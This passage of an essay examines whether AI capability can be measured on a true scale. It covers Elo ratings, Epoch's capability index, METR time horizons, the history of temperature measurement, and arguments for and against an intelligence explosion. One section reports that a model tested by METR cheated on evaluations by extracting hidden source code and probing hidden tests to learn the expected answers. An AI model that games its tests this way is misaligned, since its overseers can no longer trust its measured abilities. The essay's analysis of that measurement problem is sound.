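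LeCun thought the dispute was largely about vocabulary, and much of it was. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". But how widely an ability applies is a factual question, and the answer can fall between "one thing" and "everything".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, treats generality as a matter of degree. *General intelligence*, a reference page on GreaterWrong, sets out his view by comparing humans with other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. People aren't perfectly general, since they learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, but they can learn far more kinds of things than chimpanzees can.

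A problem that no person can solve is not an objection to this view. Someone could pick a long random string of characters and publish only its hash, a scrambled version from which nobody can feasibly recover the string. A trivial program with the string stored in it would give the right answer when even a genius could not, but that would not make the program more generally intelligent than anyone.

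Yudkowsky also separates generality from g, which need not explain why people can do things that chimpanzees can't. He compares using g for this purpose to studying flight by looking for a "Fly-Q" that explains why some pigeons are faster than others.

The useful question for AI is then how close one ability is to another. A system that can drive blue cars can almost certainly drive red ones, but superhuman skill at the board game Go turned out to require no general ability. Most pairs of abilities, such as geometry and contract law, probably fall in between.

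### If a bat set the test

An intelligence test designed by a bat might require candidates to catch moths in the dark by listening for echoes. Bats would do very well, and most people would catch nothing.

LeCun could take this as evidence that human intelligence is specialised. Legg and Hutter's formula might also give people low scores on some of the bat's tasks. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is set up to process information from the human senses, and wonder whether people would outscore some learning algorithms. If the echoes arrived as columns of numbers, a simple program might well beat a person. The bat would score close to zero under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition because it can't read, but that definition is explicitly about human abilities.

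Hassabis could reply that people can learn to use echoes, while no bat has learned to read. Some blind people find their way around by clicking their tongues, though they are much worse at it than bats.

The result of Yudkowsky's comparison of how many things each species can learn depends on how one divides up the tasks. Humans seem to win easily, but a count that treated each species of moth as a separate skill and all of human science as one could favour bats.

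A better argument is that people have made progress on the bat's task without having evolved for it, while bats have made no progress on algebra. Engineers have built sonar, and a person with a lamp and a net can catch moths at night. Humans therefore come out ahead on almost any reasonable weighting of the tasks, as long as the test allows tools. A bat would score higher if the test banned tools and gave most of the marks for catching moths. ARC Prize also had to decide whether to allow tools when Astra wrote its own maze solver.

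## Is there a unit in which intelligence can be counted?

Chess players have had a unit for decades. The physicist Arpad Elo designed his rating system so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected share of the points is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400)),

where a win earns one point and a draw half a point. If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is 0.56 and A should take 1 ÷ 1.56, or 64%, of the points. If A leads by 400, it is 0.1 and A should take 91%, which is ten points for every one that B takes. Only the difference matters, so someone rated 2400 should do as well against someone rated 2000 as a 1400 does against a 1000.

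### One history of chess, two curves

In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that a second rating system, which he called ExpElo, makes exactly the same predictions as Elo. A player's ExpElo rating is the exponential of her Elo rating. If we use 10 to the power of the Elo rating divided by 400, Elo ratings of 2000, 2400 and 2800 become 100,000, one million and ten million. A player's expected share of the points is then her ExpElo rating divided by the sum of both players' ExpElo ratings, so a player rated 400 Elo points above her opponent still gets 10 ÷ 11, or 91%.

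Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year. The same gains appear as a straight line on an Elo chart and as exponential growth of 33% a year, or nearly eighteenfold in a decade, on an ExpElo chart. Felten had used the straight line to argue that exponential improvements in computers sometimes produce much slower improvements in performance, and some readers replied that the improvement in play was really exponential.

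Felten preferred plain Elo because chess officials had chosen it long before this debate and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. Those reasons show that Elo is convenient, but not that equal steps in Elo are equal amounts of skill. Seismologists also sort earthquakes into evenly spaced classes, but each one-magnitude step up means about 32 times as much energy.

One reader objected that chess results only rank players, so how fast any rating grows is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess, but that many other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images a recognition system gets wrong. But with error rates, as with benchmark percentages, progress can seem to speed up or slow down depending on whether we count percentage points or odds.

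The reader's objection also goes a little too far, because chess results contain more information than a ranking of the players. If A takes 64% of the points from B, and B takes 64% from C, the formula predicts that A will take 76% from C, and games between A and C can test that prediction. Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, explains that an earlier formula based on a bell curve failed this kind of test because it predicted fewer upsets than happened. Lewis also notes that ratings like ExpElo form a ratio scale of winning odds, where zero is a player who always loses and doubling a player's rating doubles their odds against every opponent.

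Chess has a real unit, the rating point, but it measures winning odds under particular rules. Suppose a player wins 64% of single games against an opponent, with no draws, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points. She will win 78% of best-of-seven matches against the same opponent, which corresponds to a lead of 223 points. A player who wins 91% of single games has a lead of 400 points, but will win 99.8% of the matches, a lead of almost 1,090 points. The second player's lead is four times the first's when calculated from single games and nearly five times when calculated from matches, even though everyone's skill is unchanged.

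### The rating of a perfect player

Felten expected both curves to flatten soon, because nobody can play better than perfectly. If Alice makes a mistake on 1% of her moves and a game lasts 50 moves, she plays about half her games without a mistake, and she draws those against a perfect opponent. Even if she loses all the others, she scores 25%, so she can't be more than about 190 rating points below a perfect player. Ken Regan estimated the perfect player's rating at around 3600, based on how often the best programs err. Stockfish was then at about 3400, so Felten thought growth could continue for only a few years.

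Stockfish's rating of 3652 in April 2026 is above that ceiling, even though no engine can play better than perfectly. Ratings are relative to a pool of opponents, and the pool behind the 2026 list differs from the one behind Regan's estimate. Lewis adds that organisers of engine tournaments start games from unbalanced positions because the engines would otherwise keep drawing. The choice of positions therefore affects how large the gaps between engines look. Taken at face value, the two Stockfish ratings imply a gain of about 30 points a year since 2018, which is slower than before.

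### An Elo rating for benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model, treats a benchmark much as Elo treats an opponent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model with capability C will score

σ(α × (C − D))

on a benchmark with difficulty D, where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). This function, the logistic curve, is an S-shape that rises from 0 to 1, and it is the same curve as in the Elo formula. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

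The slope, α, describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. Going from an ECI of 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Because different models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the program can compare two models that share no benchmark, just as Elo can compare two players who have never met.

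The predictions don't change if we add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary. Ho and colleagues put the difficulty of the benchmark WinoGrande at zero, which gave GPT-5 a score of 2.65, 46% higher than the 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, which makes GPT-5's score 15% higher.

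An interval scale can have an arbitrary zero and unit, as Celsius does, but the spacing between models on a capability scale comes largely from the curve we assume. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The logistic curve places them at −1, 0 and 2, so the second gap is twice the first. If we assumed instead that scores rise in a straight line with capability, the gaps would be 23 and 38 points, and the second would be only 1.7 times the first. If we took capability to be the odds of success, the second gap would be ten times the first, though the models' order is the same under all three assumptions.

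The data give little reason to prefer one curve over another. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with cut-offs at the top and bottom, which accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. He accepts that switching between reasonable curves wouldn't change the overall picture much. He is more worried by the assumption that one shape of curve fits every benchmark. Without that assumption, the results determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

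### What Epoch AI claims for its scale

Epoch AI calls the ECI scale "linear" and writes that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It also warns that a score means nothing by itself and that other things we care about may not be linear in ECI.

Under the formula, the first claim means that ten more ECI points multiply a model's odds (its expected score divided by its shortfall from a perfect score) by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, whatever its starting score. Because the multiplier differs between benchmarks, an ECI point doesn't correspond to the same change in odds on all of them. If every benchmark had the same slope, the ECI would be an Elo rating for answering benchmark questions. Lewis thinks even that rating would accurately measure the wrong thing, because nobody knows how skill at answering maths questions converts into ability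 at maths.

The claim that equal steps are equally impressive is a separate one about people's reactions, and there is some evidence against it. Ho and colleagues estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found it less impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had softened the surprise, or that there were too few scores for the early models. Either could be true, but if we explain away people's impressions whenever they conflict with the scale, we can't also use them as evidence that the scale is linear.

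Lewis's objection leaves the ECI's ranking of models mostly intact, but the ranking depends somewhat on how benchmarks are divided. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice as much, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

### Hours as a unit

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty in a more familiar unit, the time it takes a person. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives AI models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing.

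METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve has almost the same form as Epoch AI's:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how quickly the model's chances fall as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and its odds halve whenever the length of the task doubles. It has even odds on a two-hour task, odds of 2 to 1 on a one-hour task and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a half-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes. In this example the chance of success is h ÷ (h + t), which is the ExpElo formula with the task as the opponent.

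The time horizon is thus to the ECI roughly what ExpElo is to Elo. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicted the logarithm of its time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 is a perfect fit). On their scale, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, in a fairly straight line. In hours, that is a 7.6-fold increase every year, so the same models' progress can look steady on one chart and explosive on the other.

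METR's difficulty measures have the clear advantage of coming from timing people, not from the models' own scores. METR notes that the horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work on its own, and that models usually finish a task much faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon can't do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The timed workers are also more like new hires than staff who know the project.

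Hours on this scale can't be added together either. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task is one in which each step depends on what came before.

A bigger difficulty is that a task's measured length depends on who is timed doing it. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the contractors on tasks taken from METR's own code. If only faster people had been timed, every task and every horizon would have looked shorter. This matters less for trends. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A consistent error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by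 more than 10%, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the growth rate. The growth rate could change if stronger workers had been timed on the harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out.

Equal multiples of human time also needn't be equally hard for a machine. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's difficulty estimates depend on an assumed link between ability and success, so they aren't the true spacing between tasks, but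 they do show that difficulty doesn't rise linearly with the logarithm of human time across the whole range.

### A step larger than all earlier progress

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Lewis points out that if capability is proportional to the time horizon, this 426-minute gain was a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The midpoint between GPT-2 and GPT-5.4 would be roughly o3, a model from 2025.

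He admits that this may be unfair. Opus 4.6 was above the trend, and its true horizon is very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's range as 5 to 66 hours. Measured by the 80% horizon, the step to Opus 4.6 was only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But a single step can match all earlier progress in any quantity that keeps doubling, because each doubling adds as much as there was before. The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, which METR measured more precisely, was also larger than all the progress before it.

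The oddity disappears on a logarithmic scale. Lee gives GPT-4's horizon as about 4 minutes, so the horizon doubled 6.2 times from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 and 1.3 times from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. One reader of the essay replied that we should therefore just take logarithms. Lewis answered that this makes the chart tidier but doesn't settle whether capability follows the horizon or its logarithm.

He does think the logarithm is closer to how people normally talk about ability, because the time someone needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An adult who has memorised the times tables can answer 12 × 12 much faster than a child who still has to work it out. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics, but few people would say the doctoral student was thousands of times better at maths. If task times generally behave like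 this, steady progress by AI would produce exponentially growing time horizons, partly because of how much longer people take on harder tasks.

This is a good reason not to read the horizon as an amount of intelligence, but it doesn't show that the logarithm is the correct measure. An employer who pays by the hour might value an eight-hour job at twice a four-hour one, and for her the last step could be worth more than all the earlier ones. Lewis also considers this reading but doubts that it holds in practice. While horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies first found that AI made programmers about 20% slower and later, with many caveats, that it made them about 20% faster. He concludes that money is the least bad measure available. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows its value to them, but not how much more capable the model is.

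### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Both scales seem to show AI progress speeding up in 2024, and agreement between two different methods is usually stronger evidence than a result from one. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. The doubling time of METR's horizon seemed to fall from seven months to four.

Lewis suggests that they may share a flaw. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, and they mostly tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that arrived late that year and write out long chains of thought. The newer benchmarks also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's test similarly combines two kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are single software actions that take a person only seconds, and most of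 the rest are longer jobs. The speed-up came at about the point where models had finished the first group.

Long jobs could show larger differences between models than single steps do, because errors accumulate. Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. Raising a model's reliability on each step from 90% to 95% raises its chance of finishing the job from 35% to 60%. A model that improved at a constant rate would seem to improve faster once the test moved from single steps to whole jobs.

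METR fits one curve per model across both kinds of task, so a better result can wrongly make a model look less able. According to Lewis, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls by about 25% if all the short tasks it failed are counted as passes. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% earlier.

Lewis calls his own case far from conclusive, which seems right. The older benchmarks might separate models poorly only because most of the models in the data are too good for them. Reasoning models also changed how developers trained AI, so a real speed-up at about that time would not be surprising. But Ho and colleagues' evidence for the speed-up is fairly weak even without Lewis's objection. The speed-up was slightly too small to count by their own rule, and when they tested their method on invented data with no speed-up, it reported one 38% of the time on average. A better test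 would give models from before and after 2024 the same set of tasks, with a wide enough range of difficulty for all of them.

### Three horizons for one model

The horizon also depends on what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

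| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Counting a cheat as a failure probably understates what Sol can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success overstates Sol's ability, because copying an answer takes much less skill than finding one. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

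Other choices have smaller effects, which grow as models run out of tasks they can't do. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated 14 models, whose horizons all shifted somewhat. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less. METR considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. In a note that METR (2026) published, one of the original paper's main authors complained that readers overstate its precision.

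Harder tasks can extend the scale, but only for work that someone can grade. A November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation may take a person a month, but a month of work that relies on judgement doesn't require the same amount of any one ability from a model as a month of debugging. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several powers of ten.

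### Does ability come in amounts at all?

Psychologists have argued about this for much longer. Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, objects that psychometricians assume abilities are quantities instead of testing the assumption. A statistical model that includes a number for ability will produce one for every person, whether or not ability is a quantity.

We can check that lengths add up by laying two rods end to end, but we can't combine two abilities this way. In 1964, the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to test for additivity indirectly. If a result depends on two factors, such as a model's ability and a test's difficulty, the order of the results alone can show whether the two could combine by addition. One of the simplest checks is that if one test is harder than another for one model, it should be harder for every model.

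Benchmarks probably don't strictly pass this check. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the ECI's formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. If coding is the easier of two tests for one company's models and the harder for another's, a single difficulty number for each test can't be right for both companies.

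Michell also noticed a paradox. If every question had an exact threshold, so that everyone above it always got the question right and everyone below it always got it wrong, the test would be free of error but could only put people in order. Someone who passed ten questions would rank above someone who passed nine, but nothing would show by how much. Chess ratings would likewise have no spacing if the better player always won. In all these systems the distances come from upsets, where a weaker player wins or a less able person passes a question that a more able person fails. Michell finds it suspicious that a supposed quantity would vanish if the instrument became perfect. Lewis offers the possible defence that a question with an exact threshold simply carries less information than one that people pass gradually more often as they improve.

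Michell's objection shows that the assumption is untested, not that it is false. Even without a unit, we can sometimes tell which of two gaps is larger. Democracy has no unit, but Lewis points out that most people would agree that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, that the United States is more democratic than North Korea, and that the second gap is much bigger than the first. Similarly, we can be fairly sure that GPT-5 is further ahead of GPT-2 than of o3. A scale that only orders the larger gaps is still useful, though it can't support a claim that progress doubled in speed.

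### How temperature got its scale

Temperature measurement began with a similar problem. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells its history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), which Lewis recommends as the hopeful precedent. Early thermometer makers marked the readings for melting ice and boiling water and divided the space between into equal steps. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly, but when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads about 44 and a water one about 26. They mostly rank objects in the same order, but the gaps between their readings differ. Nobody could check which readings were right, because thermometers were the only way to measure temperature.

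In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when they were built differently. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed much better, so he trusted them more.

Consistent readings still couldn't show that air expands evenly, which took a theory to establish. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used Sadi Carnot's analysis of an ideal heat engine, whose efficiency depends only on the temperatures it works between. If such an engine can turn at most a quarter of its heat into work, its cold side is at three-quarters of the temperature of its hot side. This defines ratios of temperature without relying on the properties of any liquid or gas. Nobody can build an ideal engine, but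 Thomson and James Joule used experiments on gases to work out how far a real gas thermometer departed from the theoretical scale. Their corrections made thermometers more accurate, and measurements with the improved instruments then supported the theory.

*AI Measurement Science* argues that AI evaluation needs a formal theory of measurement like those other sciences built. AI researchers could carry out Regnault's test now by splitting the benchmarks at random, calculating an index from each half, and checking whether the two indices agree about the sizes of the gaps between models. But passing the test wouldn't settle Felten's dispute. Two indices that agree about every gap will still agree if we exponentiate both, so consistency can't show whether Elo or ExpElo is the right kind of scale.

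Settling whether intelligence has a unit would take a theory that doesn't exist yet. Lewis mentions the scaling laws for prediction error, which are almost as regular as laws of physics. He also considers effective compute, which measures an improved training method by how much computation it saves. But a method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation doesn't necessarily produce a system ten times as capable when given the full amount. Carnot's ideal engine made it possible to define temperature without relying on any particular substance. A theory of intelligence would similarly have to explain what having twice the ability does, in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of tasks.

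AI also lacks good fixed points. Ice melts at the same temperature whichever thermometer is used, so thermometer makers in different countries could start from the same mark. Benchmark designers, by contrast, choose questions partly because current models find them difficult, and write harder ones when models start to pass. Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This keeps the numbers from drifting, but what the 20 points between them measure still depends on which benchmarks are in the index.

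## Can growth in intelligence be predicted from growth in its components?

Intelligence has no agreed unit, but many of the things that go into it do. People who want to forecast AI often count those instead, and argue like this:

1. Some component of AI systems, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the computing power used in training, grows exponentially.
2. That component contributes to intelligence.
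3. So intelligence will grow exponentially too.

The first premise has been true of several components for decades. The second is plausible, but it doesn't specify how much an increase in the component helps. The table shows four ways intelligence might respond if the component grew tenfold every few years, on an imaginary scale that starts at 1.

| Component | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
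| Intelligence grows in proportion | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| It grows with the square root | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| It gains one point per tenfold increase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| It approaches a ceiling of 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 1.999 | 1.9999 |

In every row, intelligence increases with the component, so all four satisfy the second premise. But intelligence grows exponentially only in the first two. Guinn's argument that machines will be only modestly more intelligent than people relies on a relationship like the one in the third. The premises give no reason to prefer one row over another.

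### Speeding up nine-tenths of a job

Speed is the easiest component to reason about, because seconds are a real unit. A formula named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s),

where p is the share of the original time that the part took and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for calculation and one for a laboratory test. If the calculation becomes a thousand times faster, it takes 32 seconds, but the test still takes an hour. The whole job is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.0009), or 9.9, times faster. Making the calculation a million times faster would only raise that to 10.

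In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses the same arithmetic to argue against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations as well as clever designs, and one slow step can delay the rest.

However, the formula assumes that the job stays the same. A scientist who could think a thousand times faster might plan her experiments so well that she needed only a tenth as many. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) points out that a rational agent will look for ways round an obstacle, whereas a heap of uranium won't try to push out a control rod. The limit is therefore less rigid than the formula implies, although some tests will still take an hour.

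Speed also can't supply a missing ability. *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good objection to treating speed as intelligence, but a weaker objection to concerns about fast machines that can already do research. Yudkowsky calculates that minds running a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and would cover the time from Socrates's birth to Alan Turing's death in about 21 hours. People invented calculus and computers in that period, whereas dogs would probably achieve little with the same amount of thinking time. The benefit of extra speed depends on the mind being sped up, so speed doesn't make a fixed contribution to intelligence.

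### Machines that design better machines

In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good added a feedback loop to the argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. His argument doesn't depend on chips improving at their historical rate, because the machines themselves would drive the progress.

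But each machine could improve on the last by a smaller amount. Walsh notes that if every generation improves by half as much as the one before, intelligence may never double. It might go from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and never reach 2.

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap in 2010 with his proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in a system's intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in its skill at designing other intelligent systems. If each generation can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 50 generations multiply intelligence by 117 and 100 generations by nearly 14,000.

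Chalmers also reformulated the argument so that it doesn't rely on general intelligence. This version applies to any capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Skill at designing AI might be an example. If this capacity correlates with others we care about, such as scientific ability, those should rise too.

Stating the argument in terms of skill at designing AI is an improvement, because someone who doubts that general intelligence exists can still take it seriously. But the argument still needs a scale, because "10% better at designing AI" requires a way to measure amounts of design skill, just as "10% more intelligent" requires one for intelligence. The link between design skill and other abilities would also have to hold far beyond the range in which anyone has observed it.

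### How much does each improvement buy?

Yudkowsky thinks the dispute is about returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further improvement an AI gets from using each improvement to find the next. He compares this to the number k in a nuclear reactor, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If an initial gain of 1 leads to a gain of k, then k² and so on, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − k) when k is below 1. This is 2 if k is 0.5, as in Walsh's example, and 10 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The first artificial reactor to sustain itself, in 1942, had a k of only 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes.

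Nobody has measured k for AI, so Yudkowsky looks for indirect evidence. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', so the gain in ability didn't take a hundredfold increase in size, and he thinks better organisation explains most of it. The brain also uses about 20% of the body's energy. As thinking became more efficient, brains could have shrunk and saved energy. They grew instead, so the extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used.

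He also argues that progress didn't slow down. Our ancestors took roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. This shows steady or rising returns only if the second step was about as large as the first, an objection Yudkowsky raises himself. He replies that the evidence from throats, tools and campfires looks to him like steady or slightly accelerating progress, but he has no scale to check that judgement against.

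Human history may also be a poor guide to what further improvements would bring. People went to the Moon partly because language let billions of them share and build on what they knew, and a species may be able to make that gain only once. Yudkowsky answers that people may have only just crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge, since they can't copy skills directly from one brain to another as AI systems might. Neither side has good evidence about how much more there is to gain.

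Chess provides clearer evidence that better design can achieve a lot with little hardware. Garry Kasparov was competitive with IBM's Deep Blue while considering about two moves a second, when the computer considered hundreds of millions. A later program, Rybka, was far stronger than Kasparov on a machine that performed 2.8 billion operations a second. Yudkowsky's crude estimate for a human brain is 10¹⁶, over three million times as many. Anyone judging the players by hardware alone would have got both comparisons wrong. But human brains didn't evolve to play chess, so they may waste much less of their computing power on other problems.

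### When the researchers run on the chips

Yudkowsky also describes a simpler version of the feedback loop that involves only speed. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe the exact numbers and expects better algorithms to matter more than speed, but he thinks faster researchers would make faster progress.

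Amdahl's formula changes this result. If a tenth of the original 18 months is factory work that can't be sped up, successive doublings take 18, 9.9, 5.9 and 3.8 months, and the time approaches 1.8 months without falling below it. Speed eventually doubles about ten times as often as it did at first. A bottleneck can therefore rule out a literal singularity and still allow extremely fast growth, at least until the chips reach physical limits.

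Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. He cites an estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling of chip capacity took far more research by the end. But this fall was spread over about 21 doublings, so each one needed only about 14% more research than the last. In Yudkowsky's example, researchers become 100% faster with each doubling, which more than offsets the extra research. With the extra research included and the factory delay left out, speed would become infinite after about 42 months instead of 36.

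The factories are a much better objection to this example than the falling productivity. Research could still get harder much faster than it has so far, and nobody knows whether doubling thinking speed would double the amount of research produced.

### Straight lines and school grades

The best-known recent argument from components is *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high school student. Training compute had been growing by a factor of about 3.2 each year, and he estimated that better algorithms contributed another factor of about 3.2, making the combined growth about tenfold each year. He expected this growth, along with changes that would turn chatbots into agents, to produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4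 by 2027. He thought models might then be able to do the work of an AI researcher.

This assumes that equal numbers of orders of magnitude produce equal jumps in ability. The school-grade labels only rank the models, though they seem evenly spaced because children move up one grade a year. Even if the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had a definite size, many different curves would fit a single jump.

Aschenbrenner's prediction of rapid progress has held up well so far. METR's 50% time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Training compute, the component he counted, has been a less reliable guide. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less of it than GPT-4.5, a weaker model. Aschenbrenner also expected gains from sources such as letting models think for longer, but he listed them separately because they were hard to express in orders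 of magnitude.

The school grades have proved the least accurate. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a profile no school pupil has. It is too early to judge the prediction about AI researchers. In METR's tests, models made large gains on research tasks that a program can grade, but they failed to design useful AI evaluations, which is also part of a researcher's job.

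### What 33 million times more transistors bought

Thorstad starts from the same kind of count and draws the opposite conclusion. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years. He expects many readers to find this implausible. Anyone who accepts it has to explain what kind of intelligence grew so much, and why a machine a few thousand times more intelligent than a person, in that sense, would have the extraordinary powers people expect from an intelligence explosion.

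His other main evidence comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, which compared performance with computing power in five fields.

| Field | Measure of performance | Effect of ten times more computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points higher |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points higher |
| Weather prediction | Error in temperature forecasts | One-third of a degree Fahrenheit lower |
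| Protein folding | GDT_TS, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a predicted shape matches the real one | 6.7 points higher |
| Oil exploration | BP's rate of success in drilling | 43 percentage points higher |

In each field, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a fixed gain in performance. Thorstad concludes that exponential increases in computer capacity lead "at best to linear improvements in intelligence-related tasks". The protein result comes from only five models, and the oil result is an estimate with the trend over time removed.

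### The same standard for both sides

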